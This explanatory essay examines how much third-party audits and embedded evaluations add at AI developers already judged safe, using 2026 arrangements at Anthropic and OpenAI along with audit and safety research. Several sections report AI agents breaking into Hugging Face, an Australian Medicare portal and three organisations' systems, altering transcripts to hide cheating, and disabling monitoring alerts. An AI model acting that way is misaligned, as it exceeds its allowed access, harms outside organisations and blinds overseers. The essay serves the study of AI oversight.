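# Measuring what third-party audits add at organisations already judged safe

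## What is a third-party audit, and on what grounds is an organisation judged safe?

A third-party audit is an examination of an organisation's claims, systems or practices by a body that neither belongs to the organisation nor buys from it. Accounting firms audit company accounts, certification bodies audit factories and hospitals, and a small group of research organisations has begun to examine the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Audits cost money, take staff time and give outsiders access to confidential information, so it matters how much harm they prevent. This is hardest to find out for an organisation that already looks safe. Few things go wrong there and few people complain, so its record will look much the same whether a further audit prevents much harm, a little or none.

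### Kinds of audit

Audits differ first in the assessor's relationship to the organisation. In an internal audit, employees check their own organisation's work, often reporting to the board rather than to the managers concerned. They can see nearly everything, but the organisation decides whether anyone outside reads the result. A customer audits a supplier to protect its own purchase. For example, a car maker may send engineers to a brake factory to check the brakes it buys, and the findings normally stay between the two firms. A third-party auditor is neither an employee nor a customer of the organisation, but may have other ties to it. The organisation often chooses and pays the auditor, which gives an auditor who hopes for next year's contract a reason to be lenient.

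Assessors also do different kinds of work. An audit in the narrow sense compares claims or practices with a criterion, such as a law, a technical standard or the organisation's own written promises. An inspection looks at a place, a machine or a piece of work at a particular time, usually on behalf of a public authority. A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do or whether it misbehaves. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. In an embedded evaluation, an outside assessor works inside an AI developer with some of the access its employees have, and may use that access to test models, check the company's practices, or both.

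| | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What the assessor sees | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The organisation | The organisation | Nearly everything | The organisation |
| Audit by a customer | The customer | Usually the customer | Whatever the supply contract opens | Usually nobody |
| Third-party audit | The organisation or a regulator | Usually the organisation | Whatever the contract or the law opens | Depends on the contract or the law |
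| Inspection | A public authority | Taxpayers, or the organisation through fees | Premises, records and work at the time of the visit | The authority |
| Model evaluation by outsiders | Usually the developer | The developer, or the evaluator's donors | The model, often for a few days | The developer; the evaluator where its terms allow |
| Embedded evaluation | The developer, in the cases so far | Varies; some evaluators refuse payment | Internal tools, documents and staff, with exceptions | The evaluator, after redactions by the developer |

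Most outside assessment of AI developers has so far been model evaluation. OpenAI describes its work with independent laboratories as open-ended testing, in which the outside team uses its own methods to reach a claim about a particular capability. The tests of GPT-5 covered subjects including deception, long-horizon autonomy and offensive cybersecurity. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with the Astra model before its public release, but SecureBio got four. According to a voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, independent evaluations often need at least 20. Even a longer test of a model would not show whether the company keeps its safety promises.

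### Grounds for calling an organisation safe

People usually judge an organisation safe because it has had few incidents, drawn few complaints, passed earlier audits, or been rated low-risk in its own reports or by outside raters. All of these are evidence of safety, but they may also be partly the result of earlier oversight.

An organisation's good record can be real and still be partly due to earlier inspections or audits. A chemical plant may have gone ten years without a leak because inspectors made it replace its valves in the first year. A company may receive few complaints because an earlier auditor insisted on a help desk that settles customers' grievances. A string of passed audits may also be partly due to auditing, because managers who expect an auditor put things in order beforehand.

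It is even harder to say what a pass means for an AI developer. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, notes that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, that its member companies want different things from these assessments, and that the lack of technical standards can make assessors' research designs inconsistent. Two favourable results may therefore rest on quite different tests. A model may also receive neither a pass nor a fail. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, lists its findings in *Scheming research*. It judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming, but for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the list records only that Apollo declined to provide a formal assessment.

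A company's own risk report may not be independent of the other grounds for judging it safe, because outsiders may have contributed to it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. For an earlier review of an Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR received the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team and written answers to questions, and it interviewed key employees. A verdict of low risk that has gone through this process partly reflects both internal audit and outside review.

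Ratings can reflect past oversight even more directly. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed them on whether they had commissioned external tests before releasing a model. OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes for AI safety, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. A grade that draws on such answers partly measures how much outside testing a company has had, so anyone who cites the grade as a reason to skip the next outside test is relying on earlier ones.

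### Added effect, counterfactual and baseline

The added effect of an audit is the difference between what happens with the audit and what would have happened without it. Investigators can never observe the second outcome, called the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it. They measure any change against a baseline, which is the level of harm or faults expected before or without the audit.

A landlord has an engineer service a flat's boiler every autumn. Suppose that among boilers of this type and age, 4 in 100 leak in a given winter without servicing and 1 in 100 leak with it, and that the two groups are otherwise alike. The baseline is 4 leaking boilers per 100 each winter. The counterfactual is the same winter in the same flat without the engineer's visit. The added effect of servicing is 3 fewer leaking boilers per 100 each winter.

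The landlord can see almost none of the engineer's effect. Her floor stays dry in 99 winters out of 100 with his visits, and would stay dry in 96 out of 100 without them. If she compares this winter with the last, when the engineer also came, she will probably find no difference and may conclude that the visits do nothing. But last winter is the wrong baseline, because his visits had already lowered the risk then. An AI developer's good record can mislead in the same way when earlier outside assessments helped to produce it.

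AI companies already reason like this about their models. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a submission to the American standards agency, argues for measuring an AI system's contribution to risk against an appropriate baseline. To measure how much GPT-4 helped people find information on making biological threats, OpenAI randomly assigned half the participants to use the internet and other existing sources, and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. It found at most a mild uplift, too small to be conclusive. The equivalent for an audit would be to compare similar organisations, or similar parts of one organisation, with and without the auditor.

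### The arrangements of autumn 2026

The question became practical for AI after a summer in which AI agents acted outside their instructions, in one case breaking into Hugging Face's systems. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at his company as well. At the end of the month, executives from both companies, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR, they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. The accord introduced no regulation. Illinois law goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028, even for developers with a good record.

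Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Anthropic's staff may otherwise share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing what they cover, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso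 de empleado* (2026).

These are the terms of the highest of three tiers, and only METR has them. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, again subject to redactions.

Anthropic argues that deep access for a few outsiders is the next best thing to making information public, because some of that information would help malicious actors or competitors. It asks that evaluators have expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. It compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that it admits the parallel is imperfect. One large difference is that banks do not pick their examiners. Experts told Reuters that they worry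 about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that the team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with the volume of internal documents, but he still preferred the arrangement to none.

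A body can meet the definition of a third party and still have a good deal to lose from an unfavourable report. Money is less of a worry with METR than with some other assessors. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, and it announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But NPR found that METR has disclosed an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies, because it works with their unreleased models and uses computing power for free. Anthropic has also taken on the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other firms.

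METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November, shows how much redaction can remove. METR had seen internal data and interviewed staff to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He added that the project was separate from the embedded evaluators. Its terms were also looser, allowing Anthropic to redact any non-public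 information. The October terms are stricter on paper, but how much they help readers will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets its categories.

OpenAI's agreements with four organisations followed on 16 November, each on its own terms. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether hard tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly to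 benefit OpenAI's researchers.

The fullest account of the conditions comes from an assessor, Transluce. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for further access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined. OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

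Under Apollo's terms, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can still use an employee's remark as a lead, and if OpenAI declines to confirm the point, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

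OpenAI calls this "deep access" and, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, says it supports the company's commitments under the White House accord. Critics compared it with the promise Altman made in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, a recently dismissed OpenAI employee who had been its technical contact for two outside investigators, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop. OpenAI replied that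 no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Better access would not meet every objection, since thezvi argues that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If so, OpenAI has let in four embedded evaluators but no auditor in the narrow sense. METR's terms at Anthropic, by contrast, expressly allow it to publish on the company's practices.

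## What could an audit add where little is going wrong?

An auditor at a well-run organisation may still find a weakness that nobody inside knew about. Staff may work more carefully because they expect her visit, and outsiders may believe things from her that they would not have believed from the organisation. Her visit can also do harm, for instance by making everyone too confident.

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, an early account of the subject, describes how audits of AI should reduce harm. It sorts audits by what the auditor examines: the AI system itself, the design of its training, the plan for its release, the company's security, or the institutions around it. An audit of a release plan, for example, should stop a company from connecting a system to tools that make it too dangerous. Apollo also expects an indirect benefit for research, because if tests reliably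 catch a misaligned system before release, developers can try again when an alignment method fails, instead of having to succeed the first time. Apollo argues for these effects but measured none of them, and as an auditor it has an interest in the conclusion.

### Finding and repairing hidden faults

A hidden fault is a weakness that exists and that the organisation does not know of. At an AI developer it might be a monitoring system that skips one type of log, or an access permission that nobody withdrew when an engineer changed teams. An audit prevents harm in this way only if the auditor finds the fault, the organisation repairs it, and the fault would otherwise have caused an incident. The expected benefit is therefore a product:

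*incidents avoided per year = hidden faults × chance that the audit finds a fault the organisation would otherwise have missed × chance that the organisation fixes it × yearly chance that an unfixed fault causes a serious incident*

A serious incident is an event that caused or could readily have caused grave harm, under a definition fixed in advance.

In an invented example, an AI developer with few incidents and few complaints has 20 hidden faults. Each unfixed fault has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident in a given year. An audit has a 30% chance of finding each fault, and the developer has an 80% chance of fixing each one the auditor reports. Without the audit, the developer can expect 0.2 serious incidents a year, or one every five years. With it, the auditor finds 6 faults on average and the developer fixes 4.8 of them, which avoids 0.048 incidents a year and lowers the expected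 rate to 0.152. That is almost a quarter lower, but the audit avoids only one serious incident every 21 years or so on average.

The formula treats all faults as equally dangerous. If the auditor mostly finds minor ones, each with a 0.005 chance per year of causing an incident, the benefit halves to 0.024. The formula also counts only one year of benefit. If the faults would otherwise have stayed hidden for three years, the original benefit of 0.048 triples to 0.144 incidents avoided. But AI developers keep changing their systems, and each change can bring new faults. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend occasional deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance, as well as fresh reviews after a new release or a serious incident and automated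 monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

The developer cannot directly count the 20 faults it would otherwise miss, but statisticians can sometimes estimate such a number from the overlap between two independent searches, a method called capture-recapture. The 0.3 is easy to overestimate because it applies only to those 20 faults. An auditor who reruns the developer's own tests may find nearly every fault the developer already knows about and hardly any of the 20.

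An auditor adds most by checking in different ways from the company, just as a backup adds most when it doesn't share the main system's flaws. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains that if two parts each have a 0.0001 chance of failing over some period, the chance that both fail is 0.00000001, but only if their failures are independent. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the guidance computer and its identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because neither could handle a number that large. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to examine the whole company, since even a model that the company never releases can cause harm.

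The 0.8 may also be optimistic. When Apollo Research wrote its account, auditors could only make recommendations, and companies decided whether to follow them. Apollo also acknowledged that an auditor may be able to show that a system is unsafe without knowing how to make it safe.

### Deterrence and slow decline

Deterrence means that people behave better because an audit may come, and it may work even in an organisation that already means to follow the rules. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, surveyed firms in roughly this position. They chose eight cases in which the US Environmental Protection Agency had announced penalties for breaking environmental law, and telephoned 233 firms in the same industries. 42% recognised the case from their own industry, but 89% could identify some penalty against another firm, and 63% said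 they had done something about their own compliance after hearing of one.

Most of the firms were already complying for other reasons. The researchers concluded that news of a penalty mainly reminded firms to check that their existing routines still worked, and reassured them that spending money on compliance was not foolish. Such reminders matter because an organisation can get worse without anyone intending it. Thornton and colleagues note that many violations occur when employees under conflicting pressures neglect the company's own routines, or misunderstand what the rules require. An AI developer's staff might stop their weekly reviews of agent logs because a release is due, and never fully resume them. If they expect an auditor to ask for the reviews, they are more likely to keep doing them.

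The survey is indirect evidence about audits. The firms reported their own behaviour, about 70% of the sites had fewer than 100 employees, and the penalties they had heard of included prison sentences and fines of millions of dollars. Aobdia and Petacchi provide more direct evidence in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*. They studied how large accounting firms inspect the work of their own audit teams. Teams could often predict which of their audits the inspectors would choose, and put their effort into those. The researchers found some evidence that financial reporting improved in the year of the inspection. After a favourable rating, the team's effort fell back.

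If AI developers' staff respond similarly, an audit whose subject and end date are known will do little to prevent slow decline elsewhere in the company or after the auditors leave. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI have this weakness. Deterrence could still have a large effect. Suppose that without any prospect of an audit, neglect would let the imagined developer's hidden faults rise from 20 to 25. Deterrence would then avoid 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 incidents a year, slightly more than the repairs do, and an audit report would show none of this benefit.

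### Credible information for outsiders

An audit can also be useful to people outside the organisation, even if nothing inside changes. In *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*, an ISCA article for accountants in Singapore, Clive Lennox explains why this is an argument for compulsory audits. Lenders and potential shareholders benefit from reliable accounts without paying for the audit, so companies may buy too few audits when the choice is theirs. The same holds for AI, where most of the people a developer could harm pay nothing towards its audits.

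When audits are compulsory, outsiders can't tell which companies would have chosen one. Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, tested whether that information matters. They studied 5,139 small private companies that had to have an audit until 2004, when a change in British law made it optional. In the first year, 3,440 (67%) kept the audit and 1,699 (33%) dropped it.

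The companies that kept the audit had one in both 2003 and 2004, so their accounts carried the same assurance as before. The only difference was that the audit was now voluntary. Their credit ratings rose, even after the researchers allowed for changes in the economy and in the companies' size and performance. Ratings fell at companies that dropped the audit. Lennox and Pittman attribute this both to the loss of the auditor's assurance and to raters taking the decision to drop the audit as a bad sign. The companies that dropped it had also paid less for their last compulsory audit, an average of £4,270 against £5,680 for those that kept it. The gap remained significant after the researchers controlled for company size and audit firm, and Lennox infers that these companies had been keeping down the cost of an audit they did not want.

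A sound company can therefore gain from an audit that finds nothing to repair. But credit ratings are opinions, and the study did not test whether companies that kept the audit were less likely to fail or whether lenders avoided losses. A better rating mainly helps the company that receives it. In AI, information prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, for example if a hospital postpones buying a system or an insurer refuses to cover one. A report that finds no serious fault should reassure them only as far as the auditor would have found such a fault if it existed. An audit will also be a weaker signal where the law requires it, as Illinois law will from 2028.

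### How an audit can do harm

Apollo Research accepts that audits could do more harm than good. Outsiders may overestimate what a test establishes, and a company may use a favourable report to cover up real risks. Developers may neglect their own safety work because they count on the auditor to catch any problem, and then blame the auditor after an accident.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, studied a similar danger after 11 September 2001, when the United States rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that extra guards could make a site less secure. One reason is common-mode error, a single fault that disables everything at once. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, explains it with Sagan's example of an aircraft, in which extra engines reduce the chance that all of them stop but increase the chance that one catches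 fire and destroys the plane. At a nuclear site, each new guard could be working for the attackers. At an AI developer, each evaluator with a company laptop is one more person through whom a spy could steal secrets.

Sagan's other two reasons are social shirking, where people may check less carefully when they know others are checking too, and overcompensation, where they may take more risks because they feel safer. For example, a developer might release a model earlier because outsiders are going to test it.

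Shirking matters most for audits, because the developer's staff may leave a check to the auditor while the auditor assumes they have already done it. For the imagined developer, a little shirking would cancel the benefit. The audit removes 24% of the hidden faults, however many there are. If the staff became less careful and let the number rise from 20 to 26, about 19.8 would remain after the audit, and the expected rate of incidents would be almost exactly what it was without one. With 27 faults, it would be higher. Lost staff time can have the same effect, since engineers who spend weeks collecting documents for an auditor are not looking for faults.

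Nobody has good figures for how strong these effects are. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. The crash apparently happened because switches were installed upside down, and Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to notice. One crash cannot show whether he is right, since nobody knows how a smaller review would have gone.

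In Sagan's numerical example, a single guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards together provide no protection. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) instead assumes that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. Combined effectiveness then rises well above Sagan's peak and never collapses. With a reduction of 5%, it rises to nearly 100%. Even on Sagan's figures, a second guard raises the total from 75% to 84% if the two guards' lapses are unrelated, and the decline starts only with the third.

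Bunn pointed out that no public data show which curve is right, and proposed collecting some from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in. He also described effects in the other direction. For instance, guards who expect to be overrun may flee, while a larger force would stand and fight. Similarly, a developer's safety staff might press a concern harder if they knew an outsider would support them. Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation. Common-mode errors made security worse and shirking added to the damage, but overcompensation did not backfire by itself. The simulation rests on assumed relationships, so it cannot supply the missing data.

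### What the audit replaces

How much an audit adds also depends on what would happen instead. The table compares four alternatives with the full audit of the imagined developer, which leaves 0.152 expected incidents a year. It assumes that the developer has a 0.8 chance of fixing any reported fault, and it leaves out shirking and the value of information to outsiders.

| Alternative to the full audit | Assumption | Expected incidents a year | Incidents a year that the full audit avoids by comparison |
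|---|---|---|---|
| No audit this year, though staff expect later ones | 20 hidden faults remain | 0.2 | 0.048 |
| No prospect of any audit | Hidden faults rise to 25 | 0.25 | 0.098 |
| A shallower audit | It finds each fault with a chance of 0.2 | 0.168 | 0.016 |
| The same money spent on internal staff | They find each fault with a chance of 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.008 |

The same audit is worth twelve times as much when compared with no prospect of an audit as when compared with extra internal staff. If the staff had a 0.35 chance of finding each fault, they would be the better choice. The right comparison depends on who is deciding. A company that wants to skip a year should compare the audit with no audit this year. A legislature deciding whether to require audits should compare the audit with no prospect of one, and a manager with a fixed safety budget should compare it with internal staff.

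Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the lowest, the best that existing practice offered in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the next level, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. A developer that already has an audit at the lowest level and is considering a deeper one should count only the improvement over its existing audit.

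Internal staff usually know the systems better than an outsider and take less time to brief. But Apollo Research argues that internal staff may go easy on colleagues they do not want to slow down, and that an outsider who works with several developers can compare one developer with another. Internal staff also cannot give the public a judgement independent of the company, however good they are at finding faults.

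### The argument that safe organisations need no audit

The case against auditing a safe organisation is that it has few incidents, so it will cause little harm. An audit cannot prevent more harm than would have happened without it, so its benefit would be small. The audit would still cost money, take up staff time and expose confidential information. On this argument, the auditor should go where more is wrong.

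An audit that found every hidden fault and led the developer to fix them all could avoid at most 0.2 incidents a year at the imagined developer. If there were only 2 hidden faults, the limit would be 0.02. The argument for sending auditors elsewhere is also strong as long as few organisations can assess frontier AI rigorously. At a developer with 60 hidden faults, an audit of the same quality as the imagined developer's would avoid 0.144 incidents a year, three times as many as at the imagined developer.

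Few incidents can still do a lot of harm, because harm also depends on how bad each incident is. Suppose the audit costs $5 million a year, including staff time. It pays for itself if the average serious incident does more than about $104 million of damage, which is $5 million divided by 0.048. With a tenth as many hidden faults, the average damage would have to exceed about $1 billion. People who think AI could cause a catastrophe expect the worst incidents to cost far more than that. Brundage argues in *The Launch of AVERI* that audits make sense even if AI is a normal technology like electricity, and matter far more if it is not. He co-founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI.

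However, a huge possible loss helps justify an audit only if the auditor has some chance of finding the fault that would cause it, since otherwise the audit does nothing to prevent the loss. Apollo Research conceded that tests of a system's behaviour can at best prove that a dangerous capability is present, not that it is absent.

The judgement that the organisation is safe may also be wrong. Suppose there is a 4 in 5 chance that the developer has 20 hidden faults, as everyone believes, and a 1 in 5 chance that it has 60. The audit would then avoid an expected 0.8 × 0.048 + 0.2 × 0.144 = 0.067 incidents a year, 40% more than if the developer certainly had 20. Such uncertainty does not always raise the expected benefit. If the developer were equally likely to have 10 faults or 30, the average would still be 20 and the expected benefit still 0.048. But an organisation with a very good reputation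 can have only slightly fewer faults than people think, because the number cannot fall below zero, and it could have many more.

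## What does a record of few incidents and complaints show?

The imagined developer is considered safe because it has had few recorded incidents and complaints. That record is good evidence of safety only if someone would have noticed and reported any problems, and if it covers enough years to rule out luck as a likely explanation.

### Incidents that never reach the record

An incident enters a record only when somebody notices it and then reports it:

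*recorded incidents = true incidents × chance that somebody notices × chance that they report it*

Suppose researchers follow 100 developers like the imagined one for a year, giving 100 organisation-years of observation. Without audits, these developers have 20 serious incidents. Staff notice 60% of them and report half of those. With audits, repairs reduce the true number to 15.2. Suppose the auditors also persuade the developers to keep fuller logs and to stop punishing people who admit mistakes, so that staff notice 80% of incidents and report 80% of those.

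| Per 100 organisation-years | True incidents | Noticed | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without audits | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| With audits | 15.2 | 12.2 | 9.7 |

Harm has fallen by 24%, but the number of recorded incidents has risen by 62%. Even a much smaller improvement in reporting would hide the benefit. Without audits, 30% of incidents are recorded. If audits raised that share to just under 40%, the recorded count would stay at 6 and the audits would seem to have had no effect.

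The error can also make an audit look more effective than it was. If staff fear what the auditor will write and report only 38% of the incidents they notice instead of 50%, the count falls by 24% while harm stays the same. Treating a change in the count as a change in harm therefore requires a separate check of how much the record misses. One way is to search a random sample of old logs for incidents and count how many of them were never reported.

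What people report also depends on how the rules define an incident. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that the law defines these narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets, began inside an evaluation, so it did not trigger mandatory reporting and an official count under SB 53 would leave it out. OpenAI considers it the most severe case of unauthorised activity by its agents so far, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026).

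Unlike a refinery or a hospital, an AI developer also has to deal with AI agents that can interfere with the evidence. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how agents altered transcripts of their own earlier actions to hide what an automated scoring system might have flagged as cheating. According to a court complaint summarised in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If newer models get better at this, the number of recorded incidents could fall while the danger grows.

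### What complaints miss

People complain when they have noticed a harm, think they know who caused it and expect a complaint to achieve something. Even large organisations can fail to notice harm from AI agents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agency that runs the portal did not notice, and Australia's investigation was to examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests that year, and two of the three did not notice, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). The victims that had not noticed could not have complained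 until the developers told them.

Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the attack, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. Tracing the attack was harder. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. It took OpenAI three more days to find evidence that the intruder was a group of its own agents. On 19 July, a list of complaints against OpenAI would probably have contained nothing about the attack.

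Complaints also miss harm that is spread thinly across many people. Suppose an AI adviser steers a million savers towards slightly worse accounts, and each loses £5 a year. Together they lose £5 million a year, but hardly any of them has a reason to check, let alone complain.

Employees are often better placed than customers to see a problem, but they may have reasons to keep quiet. California alleges that OpenAI discouraged its staff from speaking up about safety (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). If employees fear the consequences of speaking up, a lack of internal complaints is weak evidence that they have nothing to complain about.

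Complaints are better evidence about harm that users can see and trace to a product. At least eight other states are suing OpenAI, alleging among other things that its chatbot has given dangerous medical advice and encouraged paranoia. Users and their families may well notice such harm, and they know which product was involved. So a lack of complaints can be some evidence that a widely used chatbot is safe in these respects, but it is hardly any evidence about agents that a developer runs internally. Even for the chatbot, complaints may rise simply because a newspaper has covered the subject or the company has made its complaints form easier to find.

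### Minor events and grave ones

Serious incidents are rare, so managers often judge safety by minor ones, because there are more of them to count. This works only if minor and serious incidents have the same causes.

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The refinery had a low rate of personal injuries, which mostly reflects accidents such as falls and cuts. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2007 that relying on this rate had not given a true picture of process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and large leaks. A separate panel led by former secretary of state James Baker examined all five of BP's American refineries and found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable. Gloves and handrails do not stop an operator from overfilling a tower with flammable liquid,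 as happened at Texas City.

Other events at the refinery were a better guide than the injury rate. The Board counted eight earlier serious releases of flammable material from the same vent stack and found that liquid levels had been too high in most earlier start-ups of the same unit. The same kinds of events led to the explosion, but the injury rate counted them only when somebody got hurt.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. At that spot, only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick still held in the coolant. The corrosion had gone on for several years without injuring anyone or causing an accident, so nobody could have detected it from a count of injuries or accidents. Workers found the cavity while repairing cracked nozzles, which they had inspected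 because the regulator asked for checks after similar cracks appeared at other plants.

There had been small signs at Davis-Besse too. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American regulator, had seen boric acid deposits on the lid, and air filters clogged with the acid. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2004 that the inspectors had not known such signs could point to a serious problem. The Commission's own task force concluded that the regulator, the operator and the industry had all failed to follow up on lessons from earlier experience at nuclear plants.

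Both inquiries followed serious failures, so they cannot show how often a low injury rate goes together with sound equipment. They do show that an organisation can have a reassuring count and a grave fault at the same time for years. An AI developer that counts rude or inaccurate answers from its chatbot could be in BP's position, because fewer bad answers would not show that its agents stay inside their test environments. Blocked attempts to leave those environments would be more like the releases from the vent stack.

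### How late the incidents of 2026 came to light

Several breaches by AI agents in 2026 stayed out of the record for weeks or months.

| | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the victim knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three test breaches | Earliest in April | 23–24 July | 27 July at the latest | 30 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September | 24 September |
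| Hugging Face | From 8 July, with a peak on 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |

The Medicare case involved several successive delays. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs them from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of what the article describes as billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and the email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox meant for tips from the public. The agency took another four days to confirm the weakness. OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

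Some definitions of a serious incident may exclude this breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, but the agent saw non-public aggregate statistics and file names. The delay still matters because nothing in the timeline suggests that a more serious breach of the same portal would have become known sooner.

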